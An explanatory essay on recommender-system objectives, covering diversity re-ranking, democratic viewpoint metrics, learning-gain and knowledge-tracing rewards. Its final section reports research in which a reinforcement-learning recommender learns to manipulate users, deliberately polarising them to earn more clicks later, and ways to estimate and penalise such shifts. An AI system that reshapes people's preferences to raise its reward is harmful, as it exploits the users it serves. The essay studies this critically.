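Suppose a service has 1,000 videos and 100 users, and shows each user three videos. It could show everyone the same guitar lesson, news summary and documentary. The lesson and the news have a similarity of 0.1, the lesson and the documentary 0.3, and the news and the documentary 0.5. Or it could show each user three videos about a favourite hobby, never showing the same video to two people. A guitar fan would then get three guitar lessons, any two of which have a similarity of 0.9. Her history contains only one video, which is another guitar lesson.

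| Measure | Same mixed list for everyone | Three hobby videos for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the guitar fan's list | (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Novelty to the guitar fan | (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 3 / 1,000 = 0.3% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |

The mixed list is seven times as varied, but 997 of the 1,000 videos are never shown to anyone. A list can also be novel without being varied. For someone who has only watched the news, three guitar lessons would score 0.9 for novelty but only 0.1 for variety.

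All of this depends on how the designer measures similarity. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares a listener who plays two Beatles songs with one who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant. A measure that only counts how often a listener plays each song rates both listeners as equally diverse.

### Relevance minus similarity

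The simplest way to make a list more varied is to re-rank it after the value model has scored the candidates. A method called maximal marginal relevance starts with the most relevant item. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest

θ × relevance − (1 − θ) × highest similarity to any item already in the list

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on relevance. With θ at 0.5 and a second guitar lesson among the candidates, the method works as follows.

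| Video | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guitar lesson | 0.90 | already in the list | already in the list |
| Second guitar lesson | 0.85 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Documentary | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| News summary | 0.50 | 0.20 | already in the list |

The news summary comes second and the documentary third. Relevance alone would have put the second lesson in second place. The documentary's score drops in the last round because it resembles the news summary. If θ were 0.8, the second lesson would keep second place, scoring 0.50 against the documentary's 0.42.

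Because the method compares items only in pairs, it can miss redundancy. A news report about guitars might only moderately resemble the lesson and the news summary, but add little for someone who has just watched both.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process scores the list as a whole. It gives every possible list a probability, which is higher when the items are relevant and unlike each other. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, build a matrix L from the relevance scores r and the similarities:

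L_ij = r_i r_j S_ij

The probability of a list is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers its items. For two items, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

r₁² × r₂² − (r₁r₂S₁₂)² = r₁²r₂²(1 − S₁₂²)

The first factor grows with the items' relevance, and the second falls to zero as the items become identical. If each item is drawn as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction represents its content, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two arrows. This area is largest when the arrows are long and point in different directions.

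| Pair with the first guitar lesson | r₁²r₂² | 1 − S₁₂² | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guitar lesson | 0.585 | 0.19 | 0.111 |
| News summary | 0.203 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
| Documentary | 0.292 | 0.91 | 0.265 |

Finding the best list of a given length would take far too long with a large catalogue, so the usual algorithm is greedy. It starts with the most relevant item, calculates the determinant that would result from adding each remaining candidate, adds the one that gives the largest determinant, and repeats until the list is full. Here it adds the documentary and then the news summary, because adding the news summary gives a three-item determinant of 0.050, compared with 0.036 for the second lesson.

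Chen, Zhang and Zhou made this fast enough for live use by updating earlier calculations instead of redoing them for each item. Their algorithm almost always took under two milliseconds to choose 20 items from several hundred candidates. For long feeds, it can require variety only among neighbouring items, such as any ten in a row. They also added a weight θ on relevance, as in the simpler method. On Netflix ratings, accuracy peaked at a θ of about 0.7, so some variety improved predictions of what people would watch.

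In a four-week live test on a film service, the method increased the number of titles watched by 1.33% and viewing time by 1.52% compared with ranking by relevance alone. Maximal marginal relevance increased them by 0.84% and 0.86%. The test shows that variety doesn't have to reduce engagement, but it didn't include a viewer survey.

Designers can also build diversity into training, as Stamenković and colleagues did with SMORL's diversity reward.

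### Viewpoints and theories of democracy

A news feed can cover ten subjects and quote the same political party on all of them. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, argue that a measure of viewpoint diversity should start from what the news is for, and they take four answers from democratic theory:

- In the liberal model, a feed follows the reader's own interests, even if these are mostly cat videos and celebrity news.
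- In the participatory model, readers hear about the same main issues, and opinions appear in proportion to their support in society.
- In the deliberative model, competing opinions get equal space and a calm tone.
- In the critical model, most space goes to people and opinions that usually go unheard, often in an emotional tone.

Five metrics follow from these models. Calibration compares a list with the reader's history, fragmentation measures how little readers' lists overlap, and activation measures how emotional the articles are. Representation compares the mix of opinions with a target, and "alternative voices" measures how often people from minority groups appear. High fragmentation is desirable under the liberal model but undesirable under the participatory and deliberative models.

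The formula for representation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

representation = Σ_o p(o) ln[p(o)/q(o)]

Here p(o) is the target share of opinion o, and q(o) is its share of the feed. Suppose 80% of the available articles support a new road and 20% oppose it.

| Feed | Participatory target (80/20) | Deliberative target (50/50) | Critical target (20/80) |
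|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for, 20% against | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 50% for, 50% against | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Each feed is perfect under one theory and flawed under the other two, so the score is meaningful only after an editor chooses a theory.

*RADio\** (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) puts the five metrics on one scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to articles near the top of the list. The labelling is its weak point. On data from Microsoft News, a person named in an article counted as a minority voice if the software could not link the name to a Wikipedia page. That rule would count an obscure company director as a minority voice but not a famous politician from a minority.

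Most of this work also evaluates only what the system recommends. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) acknowledges that its evaluation is entirely offline and that people may still pick articles they agree with. Field experiments that add news or counter-stereotypical posts to real feeds are a better test of what readers gain.

Only the liberal model makes the reader the judge of whether a feed is good. The other three mainly concern what citizens owe each other or what society needs. Those may be good reasons to diversify the news, but a platform that acts on them is pursuing a public goal. It should not count success at that goal as a gain in user welfare without separate evidence.

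### Do people with varied tastes stay because of the variety?

For individual users, diversity is mostly a means to welfare. A varied list helps if the user enjoys it or discovers something, but not if she skips everything unfamiliar. Stamenković and colleagues cite a study by Hu and Pu that found a strong positive correlation between the diversity of recommendations and how useful people thought the system was.

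The largest body of evidence comes from music. Anderson and colleagues analysed the listening of more than 100 million Spotify subscribers. They mapped songs so that those that often share playlists were close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. They called people "specialists" if their songs clustered tightly and "generalists" if their songs were spread out, and compared only users who played similar numbers of songs. Among the least active subscribers, specialists were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to leave within a year, while generalists were only 5 points more likely. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists were 35 points more likely than extreme specialists to start paying.

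Anderson and colleagues caution that this may not be cause and effect, since keen music lovers may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. They also found a correlation of 0.56 between people's diversity scores a year apart, which gives that explanation some support because it suggests that diversity is partly a lasting trait. Pushing a jazz specialist towards folk and techno would not necessarily make her as loyal as someone who already loved all three.

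Later work sometimes overstates the correlation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites the Spotify paper as evidence that diverse consumption is correlated with long-run satisfaction, but the Spotify researchers measured subscriptions and did not ask listeners how satisfied they were.

In the same Spotify data, listening was less diverse when algorithms chose the songs than when listeners did. This may also reflect what people use recommendations for, such as finding more of the same. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of music streaming, found that people who relied on algorithms heard a narrower range through algorithmic recommendations than through human editors' picks. The reverse was true of people who relied on editors.

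An experiment can separate the effect of the recommender from the habits of its users. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. They randomly gave some subscribers podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and showed the rest podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. The personal recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90% and made different people's listening less alike, raising diversity across users by 5.96%.

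Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.51% lower with personal recommendations. The researchers measured diversity by entropy, −Σ s_c ln(s_c), where s_c is the share of a person's streams in category c. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits streams evenly between comedy and news scores 0.69. Holtz and colleagues warn that this comparison is not causal, because the recommendations also persuaded more people to start listening, and these extra listeners may have had different habits. The experiment also leaves open whether the narrower listeners were worse off.

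### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments change diversity or novelty more directly, with mixed results. In a small four-day study of a video site, *WatchLens* (2026) compared suggestions from the same category as the current video with suggestions spread over five categories. People watched for longer with similar suggestions and returned to the home feed more often with diverse ones, but left the site at about the same rate in both cases. Longer viewing is weak evidence that similar suggestions were better for them, since content that is hard to stop watching also lengthens sessions. Returning to the feed may have given people a moment to decide what they wanted.

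Commercial tests have found small gains. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) used a language model to guess new interests for users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. Two measures of novelty rose by more than 4%, and measures of engagement rose by 0.07% to 0.3%. At Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026) raised daily users by 0.069% and a measure of diversity by 0.097%. But the method corrects biases in the training data, so better predictions could explain both increases.

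*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison at Pinterest, which withheld fresh content from one group of users and the same amount of randomly chosen content from another. Showing fresh content had a short-term downside, but the long-term gain in retention outweighed it. This is good evidence that a platform should keep trying new items, but weaker evidence for varied lists, since a feed can be full of new posts on a single subject.

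Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that changes in ranking on social media take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up at a steady proportional rate, a two-week test would capture only about 28% of it. A short test can therefore measure the immediate loss of clicks from added diversity but miss most of any later gain in retention.

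None of these results measures whether people felt better off. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research that follows users' experience of recommenders over time. Surveys are especially important for news because many newsletter readers look at the headlines without clicking, so logs can't show whether a broader selection informed or annoyed them.

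### Matching each user's range of interests

People seem to like diversity less when the system imposes it. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial in which users could switch on a more diverse ranking. They clicked on 62.07% of its recommendations and 65.37% of the standard ones, and the paper concludes that diversity works best as an option under the user's control. Specialists, people with narrow tastes, would probably lose the most from imposed variety. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 Spotify users, Anderson and colleagues found that ranking songs by similarity to a person's taste instead of by popularity increased specialists' streams by 26% and generalists' by only 10%.

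Calibration adjusts the amount of variety to the person. Suppose 70% of the videos a user watches are guitar lessons and 30% are news. A system that fills ten places with the likeliest choices may show ten guitar lessons, because a lesson is the better bet for every single place. A calibrated list has seven lessons and three news videos. Vrijenhoek and colleagues adopt a formula by Steck that measures the mismatch:

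mismatch = Σ_c p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)]

Here p(c) is category c's share of the user's history and q(c) is its share of the list. A small correction keeps q(c) above zero, so the formula doesn't divide by zero when a category is missing from the list. If the correction mixes 1% of p(c) into q(c), ten guitar lessons score 1.13, an even split scores 0.08, and the calibrated list scores 0. For someone who watches only guitar lessons, a list of ten more would get a perfect score of 0, so calibration doesn't require variety for users with a single interest.

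The weakness of calibration is that it treats the log as a record of what the user wants. If 40% of a user's viewing was streamed quarrels, watched on evenings she regretted, a calibrated list would give quarrels four places in ten. A designer can reduce this problem by weighting each video in the history by its predicted survey score, or by calibrating to the interests the user states. Neither method reveals interests she has yet to discover. A platform could keep one or two places in each list for unfamiliar items and judge them by what she later says about them, since their click rate is likely to be low at first.

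## Adding educational value to the objective

A varied list may show a user a guitar lesson, but a designer who wants her to learn the guitar also has to find out whether the lesson worked. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) lists late and noisy outcome measurements among the main challenges in education, along with the system's inability to observe directly what a student knows. The value of a lesson also changes as she learns, so the same one can be too hard in January, ideal in March and a waste of time in June.

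The material that teaches users the most may not be what they click most or like best. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) compared three recommenders on about 5,700 users of NamazApp, which teaches beginners Muslim prayer. Over two weeks, users given collaborative filtering returned for the most sessions, but those given a fixed sequence written by the app's staff had the highest quiz scores. The researchers say they would need a larger trial to establish the differences. Good ratings don't guarantee use. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students who had tried an AI-supported learning environment rated it well, but when they could choose their own materials, many picked a static worked example, perhaps because it took less effort.

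### Learning gain

The standard measure is learning gain, the score on a test after the lessons minus the score on a similar test before them. Suppose a beginner goes from 40% to 60% and an advanced student from 85% to 95%. The beginner gained twice as much, 20 points against 10. Many researchers instead divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (100 − before)

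The beginner then scores 20/60, or 33%, and the advanced student 10/15, or 67%. A recommender with limited time for the two of them would favour a different one under each measure. The second measure is also undefined for anyone who got full marks on the first test.

To judge how well a recommender sequences material, researchers have to compare groups given different sequences, because a learning gain in one group doesn't show that the recommender caused it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) compared three ways of sequencing material, with about 27 students in each group. All three groups improved significantly, which mainly shows that the lessons worked.

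### Knowledge tracing

Tests are too rare to guide every recommendation, so many teaching systems use knowledge tracing, which updates an estimate of what a learner knows after each answer. The classic version assumes that she has either learnt a skill or not. It uses four probabilities: that she already knows the skill (P), that she answers wrongly despite knowing it (a slip), that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and that she learns it from one exercise.

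Suppose an app asks a user to name a guitar chord. P is 0.40, the chance of a slip is 0.1, and the chances of guessing and of learning are both 0.2. If she answers correctly,

P(knew it) = (0.40 × 0.9) / (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.2) = 0.75

She may also have learnt it from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. A second correct answer raises it to 0.96. If she had got the first answer wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.26.

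In the rise from 0.40 to 0.80, the first 0.35 comes from evidence that she probably knew the chord already, and only the last 0.05 accounts for what the exercise may have taught her. The classic model also assumes that people never forget, and it works poorly for some subjects. Beginners at programming rarely write correct code on the first try, so a model that counts only whether first answers are right could register no learning at all.

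### What teaching systems reward

| Reward | When it arrives | How a system could earn it without teaching much |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gain | After the final test | By preparing students narrowly for that test |
| Estimated mastery | After each answer | By asking about things the learner already knows |
| Suitable difficulty | After each answer | By keeping exercises moderately hard, whatever their content |
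| Engagement | During and between sessions | By making practice pleasant and easy |

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, by Bassen and colleagues, used the first kind of reward. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, their reward was based on the difference between scores before and after the course. They judged the system on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together, and it compared well with two other ways of assigning work. This kind of reward is closest to the real goal, but training is slow because each learner produces only one reward, at the end of the course.

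Estimated mastery gives faster feedback. In a simulation in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system gets 1 point the first time a student's estimated proficiency on a problem passes 0.85. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) trains its recommender on a knowledge-tracing model that stands in for the student. This spares real students from a half-trained system, but the recommender can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

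### Three rewards for choosing exercises

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Multi-Objective Exercise Recommendations in Online Education Systems*, objected to recommenders that keep giving students whatever they are worst at. Their system uses Q-learning and adds up three rewards, each with an adjustable weight:

- **Review and explore:** −1 if the student has just made a mistake and the next exercise is on a different concept, +1 if the exercise introduces a new concept, and 0 otherwise. The penalty takes priority when both apply.
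- **Smoothness:** −(d₂ − d₁)², where d₁ and d₂ are the difficulties of the last exercise and the next. Difficulty is the share of students who get an exercise wrong.
- **Engagement:** 1 − |g − φ|, where φ is the share of recent answers the student got right and g is a target that a teacher or student can set.

Suppose a student has just got an exercise on functions wrong. Its difficulty was 0.5, and g is 0.5. One of her last four answers was right. The system could give her an easier exercise on functions or a hard one on geometry, a new concept. We assume she would get the first right and the second wrong.

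| Next exercise | Difficulty | Review and explore | Smoothness | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.4 | 0 | −0.01 | 1 − \|0.5 − 0.4\| = 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | −1 | −0.09 | 1 − \|0.5 − 0.2\| = 0.7 | −0.39 |

None of the three rewards measures learning. The "engagement" reward measures whether the difficulty is suitable, and a student who gets half her answers right all year would earn the full reward without improving.

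Huang and colleagues justified the rewards with records of about 92,000 students on two Chinese practice sites, one for school mathematics and one for programming. Longer sessions covered more concepts, had fewer abrupt changes in difficulty and were of medium difficulty on average. This is weak support, because a session with more exercises will usually cover more concepts and average out to medium difficulty anyway, and session length is itself a measure of engagement.

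They tested the system in two ways. The first used the last 30% of each student's log to check whether the system ranked the exercises the student got wrong above the others. They switched off the first two rewards and set g to zero, so that wrong answers gave the highest reward. NDCG@10 was 0.613 for mathematics, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, and 0.454 for programming, compared with 0.389. The system was therefore better at predicting mistakes, which is useful for finding weaknesses, but this test still measured only how well it predicted logged behaviour.

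The second test used simulated students, whose answers came from a model that predicted real students' answers correctly more than 80% of the time. Over 20 recommendations, the version with all three rewards earned the highest total reward. But it had been trained to earn that reward, so the result shows that the training worked but not whether a student would learn more.

### Videos that are neither too easy nor too hard

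Someone who watches educational videos in her free time takes no tests at all. Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2019), in *TrueLearn*, therefore estimated knowledge from viewing. They divided computer science and data science lectures into fragments of about five minutes, and used software to link each fragment to the Wikipedia topics it covers. Their model keeps an estimate of the learner's skill on each topic and predicts that she will watch a fragment if

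|skill − level of the fragment| ≤ ε

where ε is a margin that depends on the learner. If her skill is 0.6 and ε is 0.3, a fragment at 0.8 should hold her attention, one at 1.2 is too hard, and one at 0.1 has nothing new for her. Including novelty matters because leaving early is ambiguous. A model that considers only background knowledge would treat a bored expert as a confused beginner.

The researchers counted a fragment as watched if the learner saw at least 75% of it. They scored predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. Across all 18,933 learners, the novelty version scored 0.677, compared with 0.626 for the best version without novelty. A much simpler model with a single skill per learner did as well, at 0.679. For the 20 most active learners, TrueLearn scored 0.821, barely above the 0.819 from predicting that each learner would repeat what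 she did with the previous fragment.

TrueLearn's advantage is that learners can inspect its estimates, since each skill corresponds to a Wikipedia topic. *TrueLearn* (2023), which presents a software library for the models, reports that they are part of a platform being developed for free educational materials. However, the model uses learners' past viewing to predict their future viewing. Bulathwela and colleagues cite studies that link engagement with better learning outcomes, but a viewer can finish a lecture without remembering any of it.

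### When learned sequences beat ordinary teaching

In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed about 40 experiments in which real students followed a sequence chosen by reinforcement learning or a similar method. In 21 of them, the learned policy did significantly better than every alternative on at least one outcome, usually a final test or the time needed to master the material. In four, only weaker students benefited. Another four had mixed results, ten showed no difference, and in one the learned policy did worse.

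About 70% of the studies that found a benefit compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to work. That leaves about seven that beat a sensible baseline. Results were weaker in classrooms, where only three of 15 studies found an overall benefit.

The success of learned policies depended heavily on the material. They won in 11 of 14 studies on vocabulary and other facts that students can learn separately. Psychologists have good models of how people forget such facts and how far apart to space reviews. When the policies chose between activities, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem, four of ten studies found an overall benefit and another four found a benefit for weaker students. No study found a clear benefit when the policies ordered topics that build on each other, as in a course. The policies did best when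 they had few options to choose from, a psychological theory to build on and students who were new to the subject.

The review also includes a rare comparison between a learned policy and learners' own choices. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught people German words and let some of them choose what to practise. Compared with people who practised in random order, they did 53% better, and people who followed the learned policy did 108% better. The learners' choices were therefore informative, as choices often are elsewhere, but the learned policy was a better guide to what would teach them most.

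A large trial in Taipei has since met most of the favourable conditions and used a sensible baseline. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave high-school students a five-month Python course. All the students had the same lessons and AI tutor. Half worked through practice problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels. The algorithm estimated each student's starting point, learning speed and ceiling, partly from a language model's assessment of their attempts and conversations with the tutor.

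Adaptive sequencing raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations among the 770 students analyzed, who took the exam without AI or any other device. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the effect could be very small or substantial. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008).

Smaller or narrower trials agree that adaptation can help, but the comparison matters:

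- *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used bandits, which learn from the immediate result of each choice, to pick feedback after a wrong answer. In biology, correct second attempts rose from 58.5% under random choice to 68.3%. That is a large effect, but on a very short-term outcome and against a weak baseline.
- In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), students did better on later problems when either knowledge tracing or reinforcement learning adjusted the support they received.
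- *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) used reinforcement learning to decide when students could use an AI assistant. They scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on the final test than students with constant access, but no higher than students with no access at all.

The last result is a reason to be cautious about using demand to measure educational value, because help that is always available can leave people knowing less than if they had struggled on their own.

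### Keeping learners practising

A teaching system has a better reason than most to care about retention, because people who quit learn nothing more from it. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures showing that completion rates for large online courses fell from about 6% in 2014–15 to 3.13% in 2017–18. Luis von Ahn, co-founder of the language app Duolingo, has defended its streaks and reminders by arguing that staying motivated is the hardest part of learning alone.

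Zhai and colleagues build this into their reward. It counts new knowledge and the review of old material before the learner forgets it, and it discounts future progress by the chance that she will have dropped out. On 23 million logged records from 33,700 language learners, their system outperformed other methods on estimated completion, test scores and the share of material covered. They have not tested it in a live trial.

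An example with invented numbers shows how such a reward can help and how it can go wrong. Suppose three courses differ in how many words they teach per session and how likely the learner is to continue after each session. The last column subtracts the value of the learner's time, which we set at three words per session.

| Course | Words per session | Chance of continuing | Expected sessions | Total words | Total after cost of time |
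|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 10 | 70% | 3.3 | 33 | 23 |
| Moderate | 7 | 90% | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Gentle | 2 | 98% | 50 | 100 | −50 |

A system that counts only words per session picks the demanding course and loses most of its learners. One that counts total words picks the gentle course, where a learner practises for 50 sessions but would have been better off doing something else. The moderate course is best once the objective subtracts something for the time she spends, as it should when she could be studying another way.

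The Taipei trial suggests that engagement and learning can rise together. Students with adaptive sequencing completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts on them, and the extra effort statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain in exam scores. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not randomise effort, so something else may explain part of the link. But in NamazApp, the method that brought people back most often did not have the highest quiz scores. A teaching app should therefore treat practice as a means to learning and use tests to check whether it works.

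### Educational value on general platforms

General platforms have far less data on what users learn, because their users rarely answer questions about what they watch. Most rely on quality scores for the content itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. This score could help users find useful posts, but it doesn't account for what a particular reader already knew.

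YouTube's published principles for children's videos have the same limitation, because a video can satisfy both them and YouTube's rules for teenagers without teaching anybody anything. The principles favour videos that encourage curiosity and learning, and mark down ones that are only presented as educational. The rules for teenagers limit repeated recommendations of certain videos, such as those that idealise particular body types, but they aim to prevent harm and have little to do with education.

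The business case for quality scores doesn't rest on learning either. Staff from several platforms said at Cunningham's workshop that quality often conflicted with predicted engagement, especially for political and health content. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. This suggests that a platform can favour better videos without a lasting loss of watch time, but watch time doesn't measure whether viewers learnt more.

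A platform could measure learning that lasts beyond the session by randomly withholding an educational video from some of the users it would otherwise have shown it to, then asking both groups the same short question about its subject a week later. Comparing the groups' answers would show the video's effect without a test beforehand. Few people would answer, so the method would work better for whole categories, such as guitar lessons or science videos for children, than for individual videos.

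## Preventing manipulation of users and of the welfare measure

A recommender trained to maximise a reward will raise it in any way the training allows, whether or not users benefit. It may change what users want to make them easier to please, or favour items whose welfare scores overstate their benefit. Content creators also learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it.

### Changing what the user wants

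Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean changing users' opinions or tastes in order to earn more reward later. A recommendation affects whether the user clicks, as the designer intends, but it may also work by a longer route:

recommendation → preferences → later clicks → reward

If a recommender system plans ahead and some change in users' preferences would bring more clicks, training favours the recommendations that cause that change. Nobody has to program this, and the system needs no explicit model of preferences, because the click record shows which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

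In the researchers' simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Based on studies of social media, the researchers assume that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan. Each right-wing post she sees therefore raises her chance of clicking later left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%.

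Suppose each right-wing post multiplies that chance by 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 (0.7 + 17.25), because the first seven raise the chance to the limit. A system that counted only the next click would never show the right-wing posts, since each one gives up 0.3 expected clicks.

A standard Q-learning algorithm found this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out a left-wing user's leanings, then showed mostly right-wing posts for the second quarter and left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it didn't manipulate centrists because opposing posts had no effect on them. A simple policy that chose sources at random for ten posts, then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards, so the platform would have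 lost little by avoiding the manipulation.

The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to manipulate users when doing so increases its reward, but the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. On a real platform, one warning sign would be a series of recommendations that the system predicts users will reject, followed by a rise in clicks on other content.

### Models of changing tastes

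How far a recommender can move people depends on how tastes change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three findings from psychology into formulas:

- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often. Each item moves the user's preference a fraction γ of the way towards it, so new preference = old + γ(item − old).
- **Operant conditioning:** content that is better than expected draws the preference towards it, and content that is worse than expected pushes it away.
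- **Hedonic adaptation:** preferences drift back to a personal baseline whatever the user sees, so new preference = old + γ(baseline − old).

Suppose a user's taste for streamed quarrels is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.1. Under mere exposure, ten quarrels in a row raise it to 0.72. If the quarrels stop and she adapts at the same rate, ten more rounds lower it to 0.38. Whether the change lasts depends on whether mere exposure or adaptation is stronger. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on data from a real platform. In one advertising experiment they cite, each extra exposure raised people's ratings of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar it was.

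Adding diversity to the objective doesn't prevent manipulation. The researchers simulated a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes were already moving. Under mere exposure, it achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard method by steering users' tastes across the catalogue.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking, before a recommender is released, whether it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose to infer users' preferences and predict how those preferences will change. They then use the model to simulate the same users under the new recommender. The model relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

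To penalise unwanted shifts in preferences, the researchers score each chosen item by the user's preferences at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by those she would have developed under a recommender that picks at random. The penalised systems maximise the sum of the three scores. The table shows results for simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Training | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
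|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, engagement only | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Systems trained over the long term on engagement alone earned the most engagement, but from items that users would have valued at about zero under their original preferences. The penalty greatly reduced this problem but also cut engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though few companies would agree. The penalised systems were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sum partly shows only that the training worked.

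A platform would have to estimate these scores. When the researchers used the learned model of users to train and evaluate systems, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.2, when the true figure was 3.4, so the estimate left out much of the damage.

### Which preferences count as unmanipulated?

Both baselines have flaws. Using initial preferences as the baseline makes every change suspect, including a beginner's growing love of the guitar. A baseline of random recommendations allows for natural change, but a random feed isn't neutral. If half the catalogue is quarrels, mere exposure will draw users towards quarrels, even without any planning by the system.

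*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them once he believed them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, so a system that adds up his reactions gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The conversion also counts as good if it is judged by his final preferences. Using his initial preferences instead would prevent it, but would also keep Bob a believer if he had started as one.

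The paper compares eight objectives and finds serious flaws in all of them. Its most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if the user would rate it at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they might come to have. Guitar lessons could pass if the user would welcome them both before and after learning. But when the user's possible preferences conflict, the only acceptable policy may be to do nothing.

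*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the total shift in preferences and the shift in any single step. The limits still need a baseline, and the paper acknowledges that a suitable one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. *Recommended Selves* discusses a different test, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that people can't endorse on reflection. This fits the standard of informed reflection better than any fixed baseline, but Bob might endorse his conversion afterwards. A platform could treat a large shift as a warning sign, then describe the change to users who have been through it and ask whether they approve. It could also ask similar users who haven't been through it, since approval from the first group alone would be weak evidence.

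### How selection favours errors

A welfare score can also fail when users' tastes stay the same. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and simply selecting items by their score is enough to cause this.

Suppose a service has 1,000 clips, of which 100 are excellent and worth 9 points each to a user, and 900 are ordinary and worth 5 each. A model trained on surveys scores 95% of each group correctly and overrates the other 5% by 5 points.

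| Clips | Number | True value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, overrated | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Ordinary, overrated | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Excellent, scored correctly | 95 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary, scored correctly | 855 | 5 | 5 |

The model is right about 95% of the catalogue, but the 50 clips with the highest scores are all overrated, and 45 of them are ordinary. If the service recommends these 50, users get an average true value of 5.4, compared with a predicted 10.4. Clips chosen at random would do just as well, and recommending the top 145 would raise the average true value to 7.8.

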